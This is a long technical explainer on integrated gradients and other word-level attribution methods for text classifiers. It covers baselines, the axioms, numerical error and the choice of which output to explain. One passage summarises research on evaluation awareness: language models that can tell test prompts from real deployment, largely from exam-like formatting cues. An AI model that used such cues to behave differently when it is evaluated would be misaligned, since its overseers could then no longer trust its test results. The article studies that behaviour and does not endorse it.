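# Integrated gradients and other word-level attribution for text classifiers: computing scores, combining them over phrases, and their limits

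## Text classifiers and the scores given to their words

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews or "toxic" and "harmless" for comments. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and computing a single output can take millions of multiplications, too many for a person to follow. Word-level attribution methods estimate which words mattered by giving each word an attribution score, a number meant to measure how much that word contributed to one output. People usually see these scores as coloured highlights on the text.

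*Interpreto* (2025), which describes a software library for such explanations, sorts the methods into two families. Perturbation methods change the text and measure how the output changes. Gradient methods use calculus to compute how the output would respond to a very small change. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), is a gradient method. Understanding either family requires knowing what the output is and what can be changed.

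### From a sentence to a probability

A network computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The words in the review "not very bad" are common enough to stay whole, but rarer words are split. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey, gives the example of "scrolling", which becomes "scroll" and "ing". Splitting keeps the vocabulary to about 30,000 entries, even for collections of text with millions of distinct words. Attribution methods then score each token separately, so anyone who wants a score for "scrolling" has to combine two scores.

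The network then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector of numbers. In the smaller version of Google's BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2019), this vector has 768 entries. BERT adds a second vector for the token's position and a third for which half of a sentence pair it belongs to. Twelve layers of computation follow, and each mixes information from the words on both sides into every token's vector, so by the last layer the vector for "bad" also carries information about "not".

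BERT is an encoder: it turns text into vectors and has no classes of its own. Fine-tuning makes a classifier out of it. BERT puts a special marker in front of every text, and the marker's final vector serves as a summary of the whole. Developers add one small layer on top of that summary and train the entire network on labelled examples. The new layer produces one raw number per class, the logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. For two classes with logits $z_1$ and $z_2$ the probability of the first is

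$$p_1 = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}}.$$

Hugging Face's tutorial *Behind the pipeline* shows the outputs of a small sentiment classifier of this type. For "I hate this so much!" the logits are 4.17 for "negative" and −3.35 for "positive", which softmax turns into probabilities of 99.95% and 0.05%. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, about 7.5, so adding 100 to both would not change them.

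BERT's design is still in use, though its original benchmark records have been beaten. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the same formula for the final layer and notes a known weakness, which is that the summary vector discards useful information that the other tokens' vectors still hold.

The other common method needs no labelled examples. A large language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. The user writes a prompt that contains the review and asks for the answer "positive" or "negative", then compares the logits of those two words at the answer's position. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) tested 38 models on 22 English datasets without giving them labelled examples from the tasks, and took each language model's most probable answer token as its prediction. Language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters reached a macro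 F1 (an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight) of up to 0.67. The best model overall, at 0.72, was a reranker, a type of model designed to sort search results by relevance. None of the models had been fine-tuned on the tasks, so the results don't show how prompting compares with a fine-tuned encoder.

When a language model is prompted to classify a text by choosing between two answers, the difference between the answers' logits is a convenient target for attribution. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, used this target to study whether small language models can tell a test from ordinary use. They prompted two Phi-3 models to answer "Evaluation" or "Deployment" about a given text and traced the logit difference back to the tokens. The instructions around the text also influence the answer, so Singh and Chaudhary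 set the instructions' scores to zero and reported only the text's share of the output.

### Gradients, single predictions and baselines

A model small enough to work out by hand helps with what comes next. Let $n$, $v$ and $b$ stand for the presence of "not", "very" and "bad", each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). Let the logit for "positive" be

$$F(n,v,b) = -2b - vb + 4nb,$$

and keep the logit for "negative" at 0. On its own, "bad" lowers the logit by 2. "Very" lowers it by 1 more and "not" raises it by 4, but both do so only when "bad" is there for them to act on.

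| Words present | Logit for "positive" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 50% |
| "not", "very" or "not very" | 0 | 50% |
| "bad" | −2 | 12% |
| "very bad" | −3 | 5% |
| "not bad" | +2 | 88% |
| "not very bad" | +1 | 73% |

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that input alone changes by a tiny amount. At the full phrase, lowering "not" from 1 to 0.99 lowers the logit from 1 to 0.96, a drop 4 times as large, so the slope for "not" is 4. The same calculation gives −1 for "very" and +1 for "bad".

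Gradient methods make small changes to a word's embedding, because the word itself can't be changed by a small amount. In BERT this yields 768 slopes for each token, which a method must then reduce to one number. *Interpreto* notes that a perturbation method approaches a gradient as its perturbations become infinitely small.

In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, practitioners multiply each weight by its input value and read the product as that input's contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues treat the gradient, which gives the slope for each input, as the natural substitute for the weights in a deep network. But a network's slopes, unlike a linear model's weights, can change with the input. In the small model, "bad" has a slope of −2 when it stands alone, −3 after "very", and +1 in "not very bad", where increasing "bad" also increases the amount that "not"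 reverses.

Attribution scores are therefore local explanations, which concern one prediction on one text. A global explanation describes how a feature affects predictions on average over a dataset. Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a textbook chapter, recommends local methods for investigating odd or badly wrong predictions and describes global ones as more useful for improving a model. Researchers often build global explanations by combining local ones. *BiPETE* (2025), for example, pools scores from individual patients' health records to find which medical codes drive a model that predicts alcohol and substance use disorders. Pooling can hide differences between contexts. The slopes for "bad" in the three phrases are −2, −3 and +1, and their average describes none of the phrases.

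A slope differs from a contribution in a second way. It describes the effect of changing "bad" slightly, whereas someone who asks what "bad" contributed usually wants to know what would have happened without it. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that blaming a cause for an outcome implicitly compares that outcome with one where the cause is absent. An attribution method therefore needs a baseline, a reference input that stands for missing information. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for pictures and set all embeddings to zero for text. In the small model, this means $n = v = b = 0$ and a neutral probability of 50%.

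A baseline is meant to represent the absence of information, which is difficult because the baseline must itself be an input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that a black pixel may mean that no information is present, or it may be part of a picture of something black. An embedding of zeros has the opposite problem, since it corresponds to no actual word.

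Even with a fixed baseline, a word's measured contribution can depend on which other words are already present. Adding "bad" to an empty text lowers the logit by 2, but adding it to "not very" raises the logit by 1. Both are reasonable measures of what "bad" contributed, even though they differ in sign. Integrated gradients resolves this by averaging the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Other methods resolve it differently, which is one reason they give different scores.

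### Faithful highlights and plausible ones

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, applied four common methods to the same BERT model and film-review sentence. The token "eastwood" was the most important in one highlight, the least important in two others, and somewhere in between with integrated gradients. A developer who suspected the model of reacting to actors' names could not have told from these highlights whether it did. Some of the disagreement may not reflect errors, since the methods define importance differently, but a reader still needs a standard for choosing between highlights.

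Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two standards that people easily confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output.

A highlight that looks right to a person may well be wrong about the model. Bastings and colleagues recount earlier findings that BERT classifiers trained on a large set of film reviews learn to largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". If such a classifier is given the review "The plot is dull and the acting is wooden. 3 out of 10.", a faithful highlight falls on the rating. Highlighting "dull" and "wooden" instead would match the words a person would pick, but it would hide the classifier's reliance on the rating, which is a fault a developer would want to find.

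Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual basis for the prediction. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They also reject asking people which explanations seem faithful, since anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need an explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though every highlight would be unfaithful to the model.

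Researchers rely on indirect tests of faithfulness, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the test results vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this variation, since an explanation is an approximation and has to lose something. They therefore ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, and do not expect to find one that is faithful everywhere.

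### What people use the scores for

The film ratings are an example of a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but fails when the data change a little. Looking for shortcuts is probably the most natural use of word scores. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict what type of answer a question calls for, then looked at which words the scores highlighted. Many were sensible. "How many" indicated a numeric answer, and so did "total number", which they considered a candidate for a new hand-written rule. But the name "charles" indicated a yes-or-no answer, presumably because of an accident in the training questions. The scores raised this suspicion with little work, and a few test questions with other names would be enough to confirm it.

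Word scores are also used to audit classifiers, where more is at stake. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, examined a toxicity classifier for Wikipedia comments that was 95.5% accurate. It gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 0.085. Integrated gradients attributed most of the 0.915 to the word "gay", but this adds little because comparing the two sentences already shows the bias. The scores are more useful over the whole test set, where nobody has written matching pairs. There, "gay" had a mean score of 0.272 and "homosexual" 0.085, compared with −0.002 for the average word.

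Liu and Avci then retrained the classifier with a penalty on nonzero scores for such identity terms. The retrained classifier rated the two sentences 0.141 and 0.144, with no loss of accuracy. On artificial sentences that differ only in the identity term, a measure of how unevenly false positives fell across the terms dropped from 2.77 to 0.01. This is stronger evidence than the fall of the identity terms' scores to zero, which proves little because the training forced it.

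*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines a harmful-content classifier and finds that, in harmless comments the model wrongly flagged, the scores are concentrated on isolated trigger words. The comparison is qualitative and rests on a few representative cases. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a model that predicts the outcomes of court cases. The clerks' notes had a mean score of 110.7, compared with 42.0 for structured case data and 18.8 for prior charges, and defendants' demographics scored lower still. The notes also ranked first in experiments that removed inputs. The study concludes that the model relies more on legally relevant content than on demographics. This holds for the demographic fields themselves, but the notes can also hint at defendants' demographics, and a single score for the whole block of text would not reveal this.

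The last use is to study the texts more than the model's faults. If a classifier can tell two sets of texts apart, its pooled token scores can suggest which wording separates them. Singh and Chaudhary did this with their "Evaluation" and "Deployment" labels. They scored the tokens of 300 prompts, dropped tokens that occurred fewer than three times, and listed those that pushed hardest towards either answer. In the smaller of the two Phi-3 models, the top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total signal, much of it on multiple-choice delimiters and stiff, exam-like formatting. In the larger model, the top 5% accounted for about 45%. Singh and Chaudhary infer that the larger model takes in the meaning of the whole prompt. The scores are consistent with that, but they would also be more spread out if the larger model used many small surface cues at once, or if the method produced noisier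 scores on a larger network.

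## Computing integrated gradients for a text

Even a word that decides a prediction can have a gradient of zero. This happens when the output has levelled off, and Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a function of one input,

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x).$$

ReLU is a standard component of neural networks that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ therefore rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays at 1 after that. The output rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, and only $x$ can have caused the rise. But the function is flat at $x=2$, so the gradient there is 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input value, as practitioners do with the weights of a linear model, still gives 0.

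A text classifier's probabilities level off when it is confident. In Hugging Face's tutorial, the probability of "negative" for "I hate this so much!" was 99.95%. The slope of a probability $p$ with respect to the difference between two logits is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50% but only about 0.0005 at 99.95%. Every word's gradient is multiplied by this slope, so the gradient shrinks even for the word that made the classifier so confident.

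Integrated gradients averages the slopes along the whole path from the baseline to the input. Between 0 and 2, the function $f$ has a slope of 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full rise in $f$.

### From the integral to one score per token

For a network output $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the score of input coordinate $i$ is

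$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way that every coordinate has moved from its baseline value to its input value, so the network receives the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ and the actual text at $\alpha = 1$. The integral is the average slope along the straight line from baseline to input, and the factor in front turns the slope into a change in output. A coordinate with the same value in the baseline and the input always scores 0.

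Nobody can integrate a real network by hand, so software averages the slopes at $m$ points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Each point requires running the network once and computing its gradient. With a single step and a baseline of zero, the formula reduces to the gradient times the input, as *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes.

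In a text classifier, the coordinates are the entries of the token embeddings, so a BERT model yields 768 scores per token. The usual remedy is to add them up. If $e_{tj}$ is entry $j$ of token $t$'s embedding and $e'_{tj}$ is the same entry in the baseline, the token's score is

$$A_t = \sum_{j} (e_{tj} - e'_{tj})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{tj}}\,d\alpha,$$

with the slopes taken along the same line as before. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a software tutorial, recommends this sum because the token scores then still add up to the change in output. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) takes the same sum for the same reason.

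Some researchers use the length of the vector of scores instead, as *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) does in its version of integrated gradients. If a token's three coordinates score +0.9, −1.1 and −0.3, their sum is −0.5, while the length is about 1.45. The length reflects the token's effect on the output through several coordinates, but it doesn't indicate which class the token supports, and adding such lengths together gives no meaningful total.

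Summing the coordinates' scores gives a token the same score that integrated gradients would give a single variable that moves the token's whole embedding from its baseline value to its actual value. This follows from the chain rule, by which the slope of the output with respect to that variable is the sum of the coordinates' slopes, each multiplied by the distance that coordinate travels. The variables $n$, $v$ and $b$ of the small model are of this kind, which is why the model needs only one number per word.

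### "Not very bad" worked out

The logit for "positive" in the small model is $F = -2b - vb + 4nb$. The values $n$, $v$ and $b$ increase at the same rate along the straight line from the empty text to "not very bad", so $n = v = b = \alpha$ at every point.

| Word | Slope in general | Slope on the line | Average slope, which is the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | $4b$ | $4\alpha$ | +2 |
| "very" | $-b$ | $-\alpha$ | −0.5 |
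| "bad" | $-2 - v + 4n$ | $-2 + 3\alpha$ | −0.5 |

The scores add up to 1, the logit for the full phrase minus the baseline logit of 0. The slope for "bad" starts at −2, where the other words are absent, and ends at +1, where "not" is fully present. The score of −0.5 for "bad" is the average slope along the path.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) derives a rule that gives the same scores without an integral. When a function is a product of inputs and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients divides the product's value among the inputs in proportion to their powers. Each input in the small model has a power of 1, so the value of each product is divided evenly among its inputs. The term $-2b$ gives −2 to "bad", $-vb$ gives −0.5 each to "very" and "bad", and $4nb$ gives +2 each to "not" and "bad".

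"Very" and "bad" thus get the same score, −0.5, for different reasons. "Very" gets only its half of a small interaction with "bad". "Bad" gets −2 of its own, another −0.5 from the interaction with "very", and +2 because "not" reverses it. Someone who sees only the highlights can't tell these cases apart. Adding "not" to "very bad" raises the classifier's output by 4, but "not" scores only +2 because "bad" receives the other half.

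### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues chose integrated gradients on the basis of axioms, properties that they thought any attribution method should have. They had considered testing methods empirically, but found that a bad test result could come from the altered inputs, from a misbehaving model or from the attribution method, and no test they could think of separated the three. The main axioms are these:

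- Sensitivity requires a nonzero score for an input if it is the only one that differs from the baseline and the output differs too. The plain gradient fails this on $f$. A companion axiom, often called dummy, requires a score of 0 for any input that the function does not depend on.
- Implementation invariance requires identical scores for two networks that give the same output on every input. Training can arrive at different internal settings that compute the same function, and the scores should not depend on which of them it happened to reach.
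- Linearity requires that the scores for a weighted sum of two networks equal the same weighted sum of their separate scores.
- Completeness requires that the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.
- Symmetry requires equal scores for two inputs that can swap places without changing the function, provided they have equal values in the text and equal values in the baseline.

Completeness follows from the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus:

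$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) &= \int_0^1 \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha \\
&= \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha}F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha = F(x) - F(x').
\end{aligned}$$

Sensitivity then follows, because if only one input differs from the baseline, all the others score 0 and that input gets the whole change in output.

The proof assumes that adding up a function's slopes recovers the function, which is not true of every function. Sundararajan and colleagues required only that the function be continuous and have slopes almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase, for example, climbs continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions with a limit on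 their steepness, provided the slopes exist at almost every point of the line itself. This last condition fails even for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the two inputs are always equal and the slopes exist at no point. Such exact ties are probably rare with real embeddings, but sudden jumps in the output are a practical problem for some language models, as the numerical results below show.

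Many different sets of scores satisfy completeness. If the path brings in "bad" first, then "very" and then "not", the scores are −2, −1 and +4, which also add up to 1. We therefore need the other axioms to justify the straight line.

### The uniqueness claim and its corrections

Sundararajan and colleagues made two claims to show that integrated gradients is special, and both turned out to need correction. The first was that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness together. A path method averages slopes as integrated gradients does, but may take any path from the baseline to the input. The second was that the straight line, which integrated gradients uses, is the only path that also preserves symmetry.

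The first relied on a theorem from economics about dividing the cost of a joint project among its participants. In that setting, more demand never lowers the cost, and nobody's share is negative. But adding "bad" to an empty text lowers a classifier's logit for "positive". Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, show that this difference makes the claim false as stated. Their counterexample computes scores along a path that doubles back on itself. The method satisfies the four axioms, but it can give a negative score for a function that only ever rises, which no average over forward-moving paths can do.

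Their repair is an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as the inputs move from their baseline values towards their actual ones, no input may receive a negative score. With this addition, the methods that satisfy the axioms are exactly the averages over forward-moving paths. The axioms therefore still allow methods that average over several paths, such as the rival method of Shapley values.

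As for the second claim, Lerma and Lucas found that symmetry constrains the path less than it seems to. It applies only to pairs of inputs that share both a starting value and an ending value. For any other pair the path can curve, and Lerma and Lucas construct a rule that uses a straight line when symmetry requires one and a curve otherwise. They call their example artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines because of it. Still, two entries of a word embedding almost never have the same value, so the axiom rarely constrains the path for actual texts.

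Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap by adding affine scale invariance, which requires that the scores not depend on the units of the inputs. For example, a score for temperature should be the same in Fahrenheit and Celsius. Among methods that use a single forward-moving path, only integrated gradients satisfies both affine scale invariance and symmetry. They also characterise the method in three other ways, one of which starts from the rule for dividing products.

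Integrated gradients is unique if you accept a particular set of axioms, and its uniqueness depends largely on the less familiar ones. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best attribution method exists. In the small model, the dispute is over whether "not" and "bad" should share the +4 equally. The two words play the same role in the arithmetic, but a linguist might well prefer to credit the negation to "not".

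### Numerical error and how to check for it

The integral that gave the exact scores for "not very bad" is easy to solve. The $m$-step sum has an error because it uses the slopes at the right-hand end of each step, which differ from the average slopes over that step.

| Steps | "not" | "very" | "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | −1 | +1 | 4 |
| 2 | +3 | −0.75 | +0.25 | 2.5 |
| 4 | +2.5 | −0.625 | −0.125 | 1.75 |
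| 20 | +2.1 | −0.525 | −0.425 | 1.15 |
| 100 | +2.02 | −0.505 | −0.485 | 1.03 |
| exact | +2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

With one or two steps, the score for "bad" has the wrong sign. The sum is $1 + 3/m$, so it exceeds the correct value by $3/m$, which halves each time the number of steps doubles. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports that the error shrinks at roughly the same rate for a variant of the method on artificial data with 100 features.

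Nobody knows the exact scores of a real network, but completeness provides a check, because the scores should sum to $F(x) - F(x')$ and both outputs are easy to compute. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for smooth functions, the size of the gap between the sum and this difference equals the error in the numerical integral of the total change. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the difference, and they advise using more steps when it is further off. The small model needs 60 steps to come within 5%. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network, which was highly nonlinear.

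Later work on language models often uses step counts near the upper end of these ranges. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps. About 500 were enough for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, but a Qwen model converged more slowly and less evenly, so the study used 1,000 for it. The number of steps needed can also vary between baselines within one calculation. *XU-RS* (2026) averaged over 128 baselines, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five.

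Choosing the points better can save a lot of computation. In the small model, the slopes change at a constant rate, so a single step would give the exact scores if the sum used the middle of each step. Seldon's tutorial uses 50 points spaced by the Gauss–Legendre rule, which is exact for a much wider range of smooth curves.

A small gap does not prove that the individual scores are right, because their errors can cancel. Suppose "very" were as strong as "not", so that the logit was $-2b - 4vb + 4nb$. The exact scores for "not", "very" and "bad" would be +2, −2 and −2. A single step gives +4, −4 and −2. Both sets add up to the correct total of −2, but the single-step scores for "not" and "very" are twice what they should be. Comparing the word scores at two step counts would expose the error.

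That comparison is essential for methods that force the sum to be correct. *IG-Lens* (2026), which traces a model's probability through its layers, assigns each step the change in output observed across it. The total is then correct for any number of steps, even one, so checking it no longer tests anything.

The opposite problem is a gap that doesn't close as steps are added. Some language models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. As the embeddings move along the line, the router may switch to other sub-networks, making the output jump in a way the slopes don't capture. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measured the gap for OLMoE, one such model, on 60 questions. The median gap was 56% of the change in output at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. When the router was made to keep its choices for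 the actual text, the gap fell steadily from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. Most of the error therefore came from the switching, and extra steps alone would not have removed it.

Even so, the scores with the large gap still had some use for ranking tokens. Nguyen found that, for 91% of the targets, removing the highest-scoring tokens affected the output more than removing tokens in random order. The size of the gap was only weakly related to how well a ranking did. But with a gap this large, the scores can't be read as exact shares of the output.

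### Logit, probability or difference

The output to explain can be the logit of one class, its probability, or the difference between two logits. In the small model, the "positive" logit equals the difference between the two logits because the "negative" logit is always 0. Suppose the network added $5v$ to both logits. The probabilities would stay the same for every text, but by linearity the score of "very" for the "positive" logit would rise by 5, from −0.5 to +4.5. The word would seem to be strong evidence for "positive" even though it favours "negative".

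*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) carried out this kind of manipulation on an image classifier. Adding the same term to all logits badly distorted the heat maps computed from the logits but did not change those computed from the probabilities. The manipulation was deliberate, but nothing in ordinary training prevents the logits from sharing a term. Subtracting one logit from the other removes any shared term.

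Probabilities are immune too, but using them changes the scale and weighting of the scores. For "not very bad", integrated gradients on the probability gives +0.477 to "not", −0.119 to "very" and −0.127 to "bad", which add up to 0.231, the rise from 50% to 73.1%. "Very" and "bad" no longer tie because the factor $p(1-p)$ weights some parts of the line more than others. In a more confident prediction, most of the scores would come from the part of the line where the probability was still changing, and evidence added after it levelled off would count for little.

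Nguyen compared the choices on 120 questions, scoring the prompt's tokens for the same answers from OLMoE. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.62 between logit and probability scores, 0.57 between logit and log-probability scores, and 0.47 between the scores for probability and log-probability, even though log-probability is the logarithm of probability. The choice clearly affects how tokens are ranked here, but a classifier may behave differently because these are answers generated by a language model, not class labels.

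Papers disagree about which output is best. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues that path methods such as integrated gradients may be more robust with probabilities, and also suggests log-probabilities as an option. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that such methods did better with logits. Both papers deal mainly with images, and neither settles the question for text.

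For two labels, the logit difference seems the safest default. It cancels terms shared by both logits, does not level off as the probability does, and is easy to interpret, since the scores show which words favour one label over the other. The film-review tutorial for Captum, a PyTorch library, in effect uses this method. Its classifier has a single raw output, equivalent to the difference between two logits, which a sigmoid function turns into the probability of "positive".

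With more than two labels, someone has to choose which other label to compare against. A review could be "positive" rather than "negative" or rather than "neutral", and different words may matter for each comparison. Explaining the label's probability combines all the comparisons. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows this for Grad-CAM, a method that makes heat maps for images. The map for a class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's logit map and every other class's logit map, with more weight for more probable classes.

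The sign of a score is always relative to the output being explained. In Seldon's tutorial, that output is the class the model predicted, and the model classified "I love you, I like you, but I also kind of dislike you" as negative. "Dislike" therefore has a positive score and "love" a negative one.

### Layers, special tokens and display

The embeddings are the earliest place where the method can start. It can also be applied to later layers, but these have already mixed information from different words, so a score for the position of "bad" is no longer a score for that word alone. BERT's embeddings combine word and position, so there is also a choice of which vector to scale. Scaling the combined vector down to zero removes the position along with the word, while scaling only the word vector keeps the position intact along the whole path from baseline to input.

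Choosing a baseline also means deciding what to do with special tokens, such as the marker that BERT puts in front of every text. Seldon's tutorial and Potts's lecture slides, *Analysis methods in NLP*, both keep the start and end markers unchanged in the baseline. The markers then score exactly 0, and the words' scores account for the whole change in output.

If the markers are allowed to vary, they can receive a large share of the attribution. In Nguyen's experiments on OLMoE, the chat template's tokens received 36% of the total absolute attribution, and the question itself only 25%. Much of the template's share went to the beginning-of-text token. *Jacobian Scopes* likewise reports that integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline concentrated on the earliest tokens of large language models, and concludes that the method performs poorly in that setting.

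Holding the instructions of a prompt fixed too, so that only the review receives scores, is reasonable, but it can change the scores of the remaining words and not only their share of the total. If "not" stays fully present in the baseline of the small model, the output still rises from 0 to 1, but the slope of "bad" is now $2 - \alpha$ along the line. Its score rises from −0.5 to +1.5, while "very" stays at −0.5. Singh and Chaudhary instead set the scores of their instructions to zero after the calculation. This leaves the other scores unchanged, but they no longer add up to the full change in output.

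Software often rescales the scores before colouring the words, which also changes their sum. Captum's tutorial divides them by the length of the vector of token scores. This preserves signs and proportions within a text, but scores from different texts are no longer comparable. Potts also subtracts the mean first. For "not very bad", the subtraction alone turns +2, −0.5 and −0.5 into about +1.67, −0.83 and −0.83, and a word with a raw score of 0 would appear as evidence against "positive". Adding scores over a phrase or comparing them between texts therefore requires the raw values, and rescaling should be used only for display.

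## Choosing the baseline and the path

The words in "not very bad" score +2, −0.5 and −0.5 when measured from an empty text, but +4, −1 and 0 from a baseline that already contains "bad". A real classifier needs some vector in place of a missing word, and each candidate vector represents a different way for the word to be missing.

| Baseline | What "absence" means | Familiar from training? |
|---|---|---|
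| Zero vector | no signal in the word's place | no |
| Padding token | unused space | only at positions the model ignores |
| Mask token | a hidden word | yes for BERT, but only for some of the tokens in a text |
| Unknown token | a word outside the vocabulary | often in older models with whole-word vocabularies, rarely in BERT |
| Average embedding | a blend of all words | no |
| Many real texts | some other text of the same kind | yes |

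Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the output at the baseline is near zero. By completeness, the scores then add up to approximately the output, so readers can interpret them without referring to the baseline. With two classes, this advice suits the logit difference, where 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, but not the probability of "positive", where 0 means a confident "negative".

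### The case for each baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the zero vector as a baseline by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so that in the limit a word of no importance would have an embedding of length zero. They concede that a text of zero vectors is not a valid input. Their argument also seems weaker for BERT, which learns its embeddings mainly by predicting hidden words before it sees any class labels, so a short embedding need not mean that a word is unimportant for sentiment.

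*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no discernible pattern in the integrated-gradients scores for a question-answering model, and speculated that the zero vector is a poor baseline for word embeddings. This is weak evidence against the zero vector, since scores can be faithful without showing a clear pattern. The zero vector remains a common baseline, and *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) uses it with BERT.

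Padding tokens fill short texts up to a common length, and models normally ignore their positions. *Token Prediction as Implicit Classification to Identify LLM-Generated Text* (2023) uses them as the baseline for a detector of machine-written text. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that the padding embedding is untrained, so it may happen to be close to some words and far from others. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, suspect that training does change it. Either way, a padding baseline puts the padding embedding in positions the model reads.

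Both papers prefer the mask token as the baseline, because in BERT's training it can stand in for any word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a stronger case for using it with a diffusion language model, which learns to restore masked tokens at every position. For such a model, the mask comes to mean "no information at this position", whereas a model that writes from left to right has no trained equivalent. Only the two ends of the path from mask to word are states the model was trained on, not the whole path as the paper states, because training presents either a mask or a word and never a mixture of them.

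A model can also guess a masked word from its context. In "the film was not very [MASK]", the hidden word is more likely to be "good" than "bad", so a classifier may lean towards "negative" even though the text contains no word of praise or blame. An all-mask baseline is also unlike the inputs BERT was trained on, which had only about 15% of their tokens hidden.

Bastings and colleagues list the unknown token and the average embedding as other possible baselines, and they used the unknown token for a model that had no mask token. The unknown token is neutral only if rare words were about equally common in both classes during training. The average embedding is at the center of the vocabulary's embeddings, but it may not be close to any word's embedding.

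Real texts avoid invalid inputs, at least at the ends of the path. The method computes scores from each of $R$ reference texts and averages them:

$$\bar{A}_t = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} A_t\big(x;\,x'^{(r)}\big).$$

The averages add up to the output for $x$ minus the mean output for the reference texts. If the small model's references are an empty text and the text "bad", the scores for "not very bad" are +3, −0.75 and −0.25. They add up to 2 because the references have a mean logit of −1. A balanced set of positive and negative reviews should have a mean closer to 0. The drawback is that the method compares words by position, so the third word of a review is compared with whatever comes third in each reference.

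### Baselines compared on real classifiers

Sinha Roy and Kundu measured the model's output for mask and padding baselines of different lengths. With masks, the output was 1.36 for one token, 0.05 for 25 and 0.07 for 100. With padding, it was 1.40, 0.80 and 1.12. Values above 1 can't be probabilities, so these are presumably logits. If each is the logit of one class, a value near 0 doesn't necessarily mean that the prediction is neutral, because that also depends on the other class's logit.

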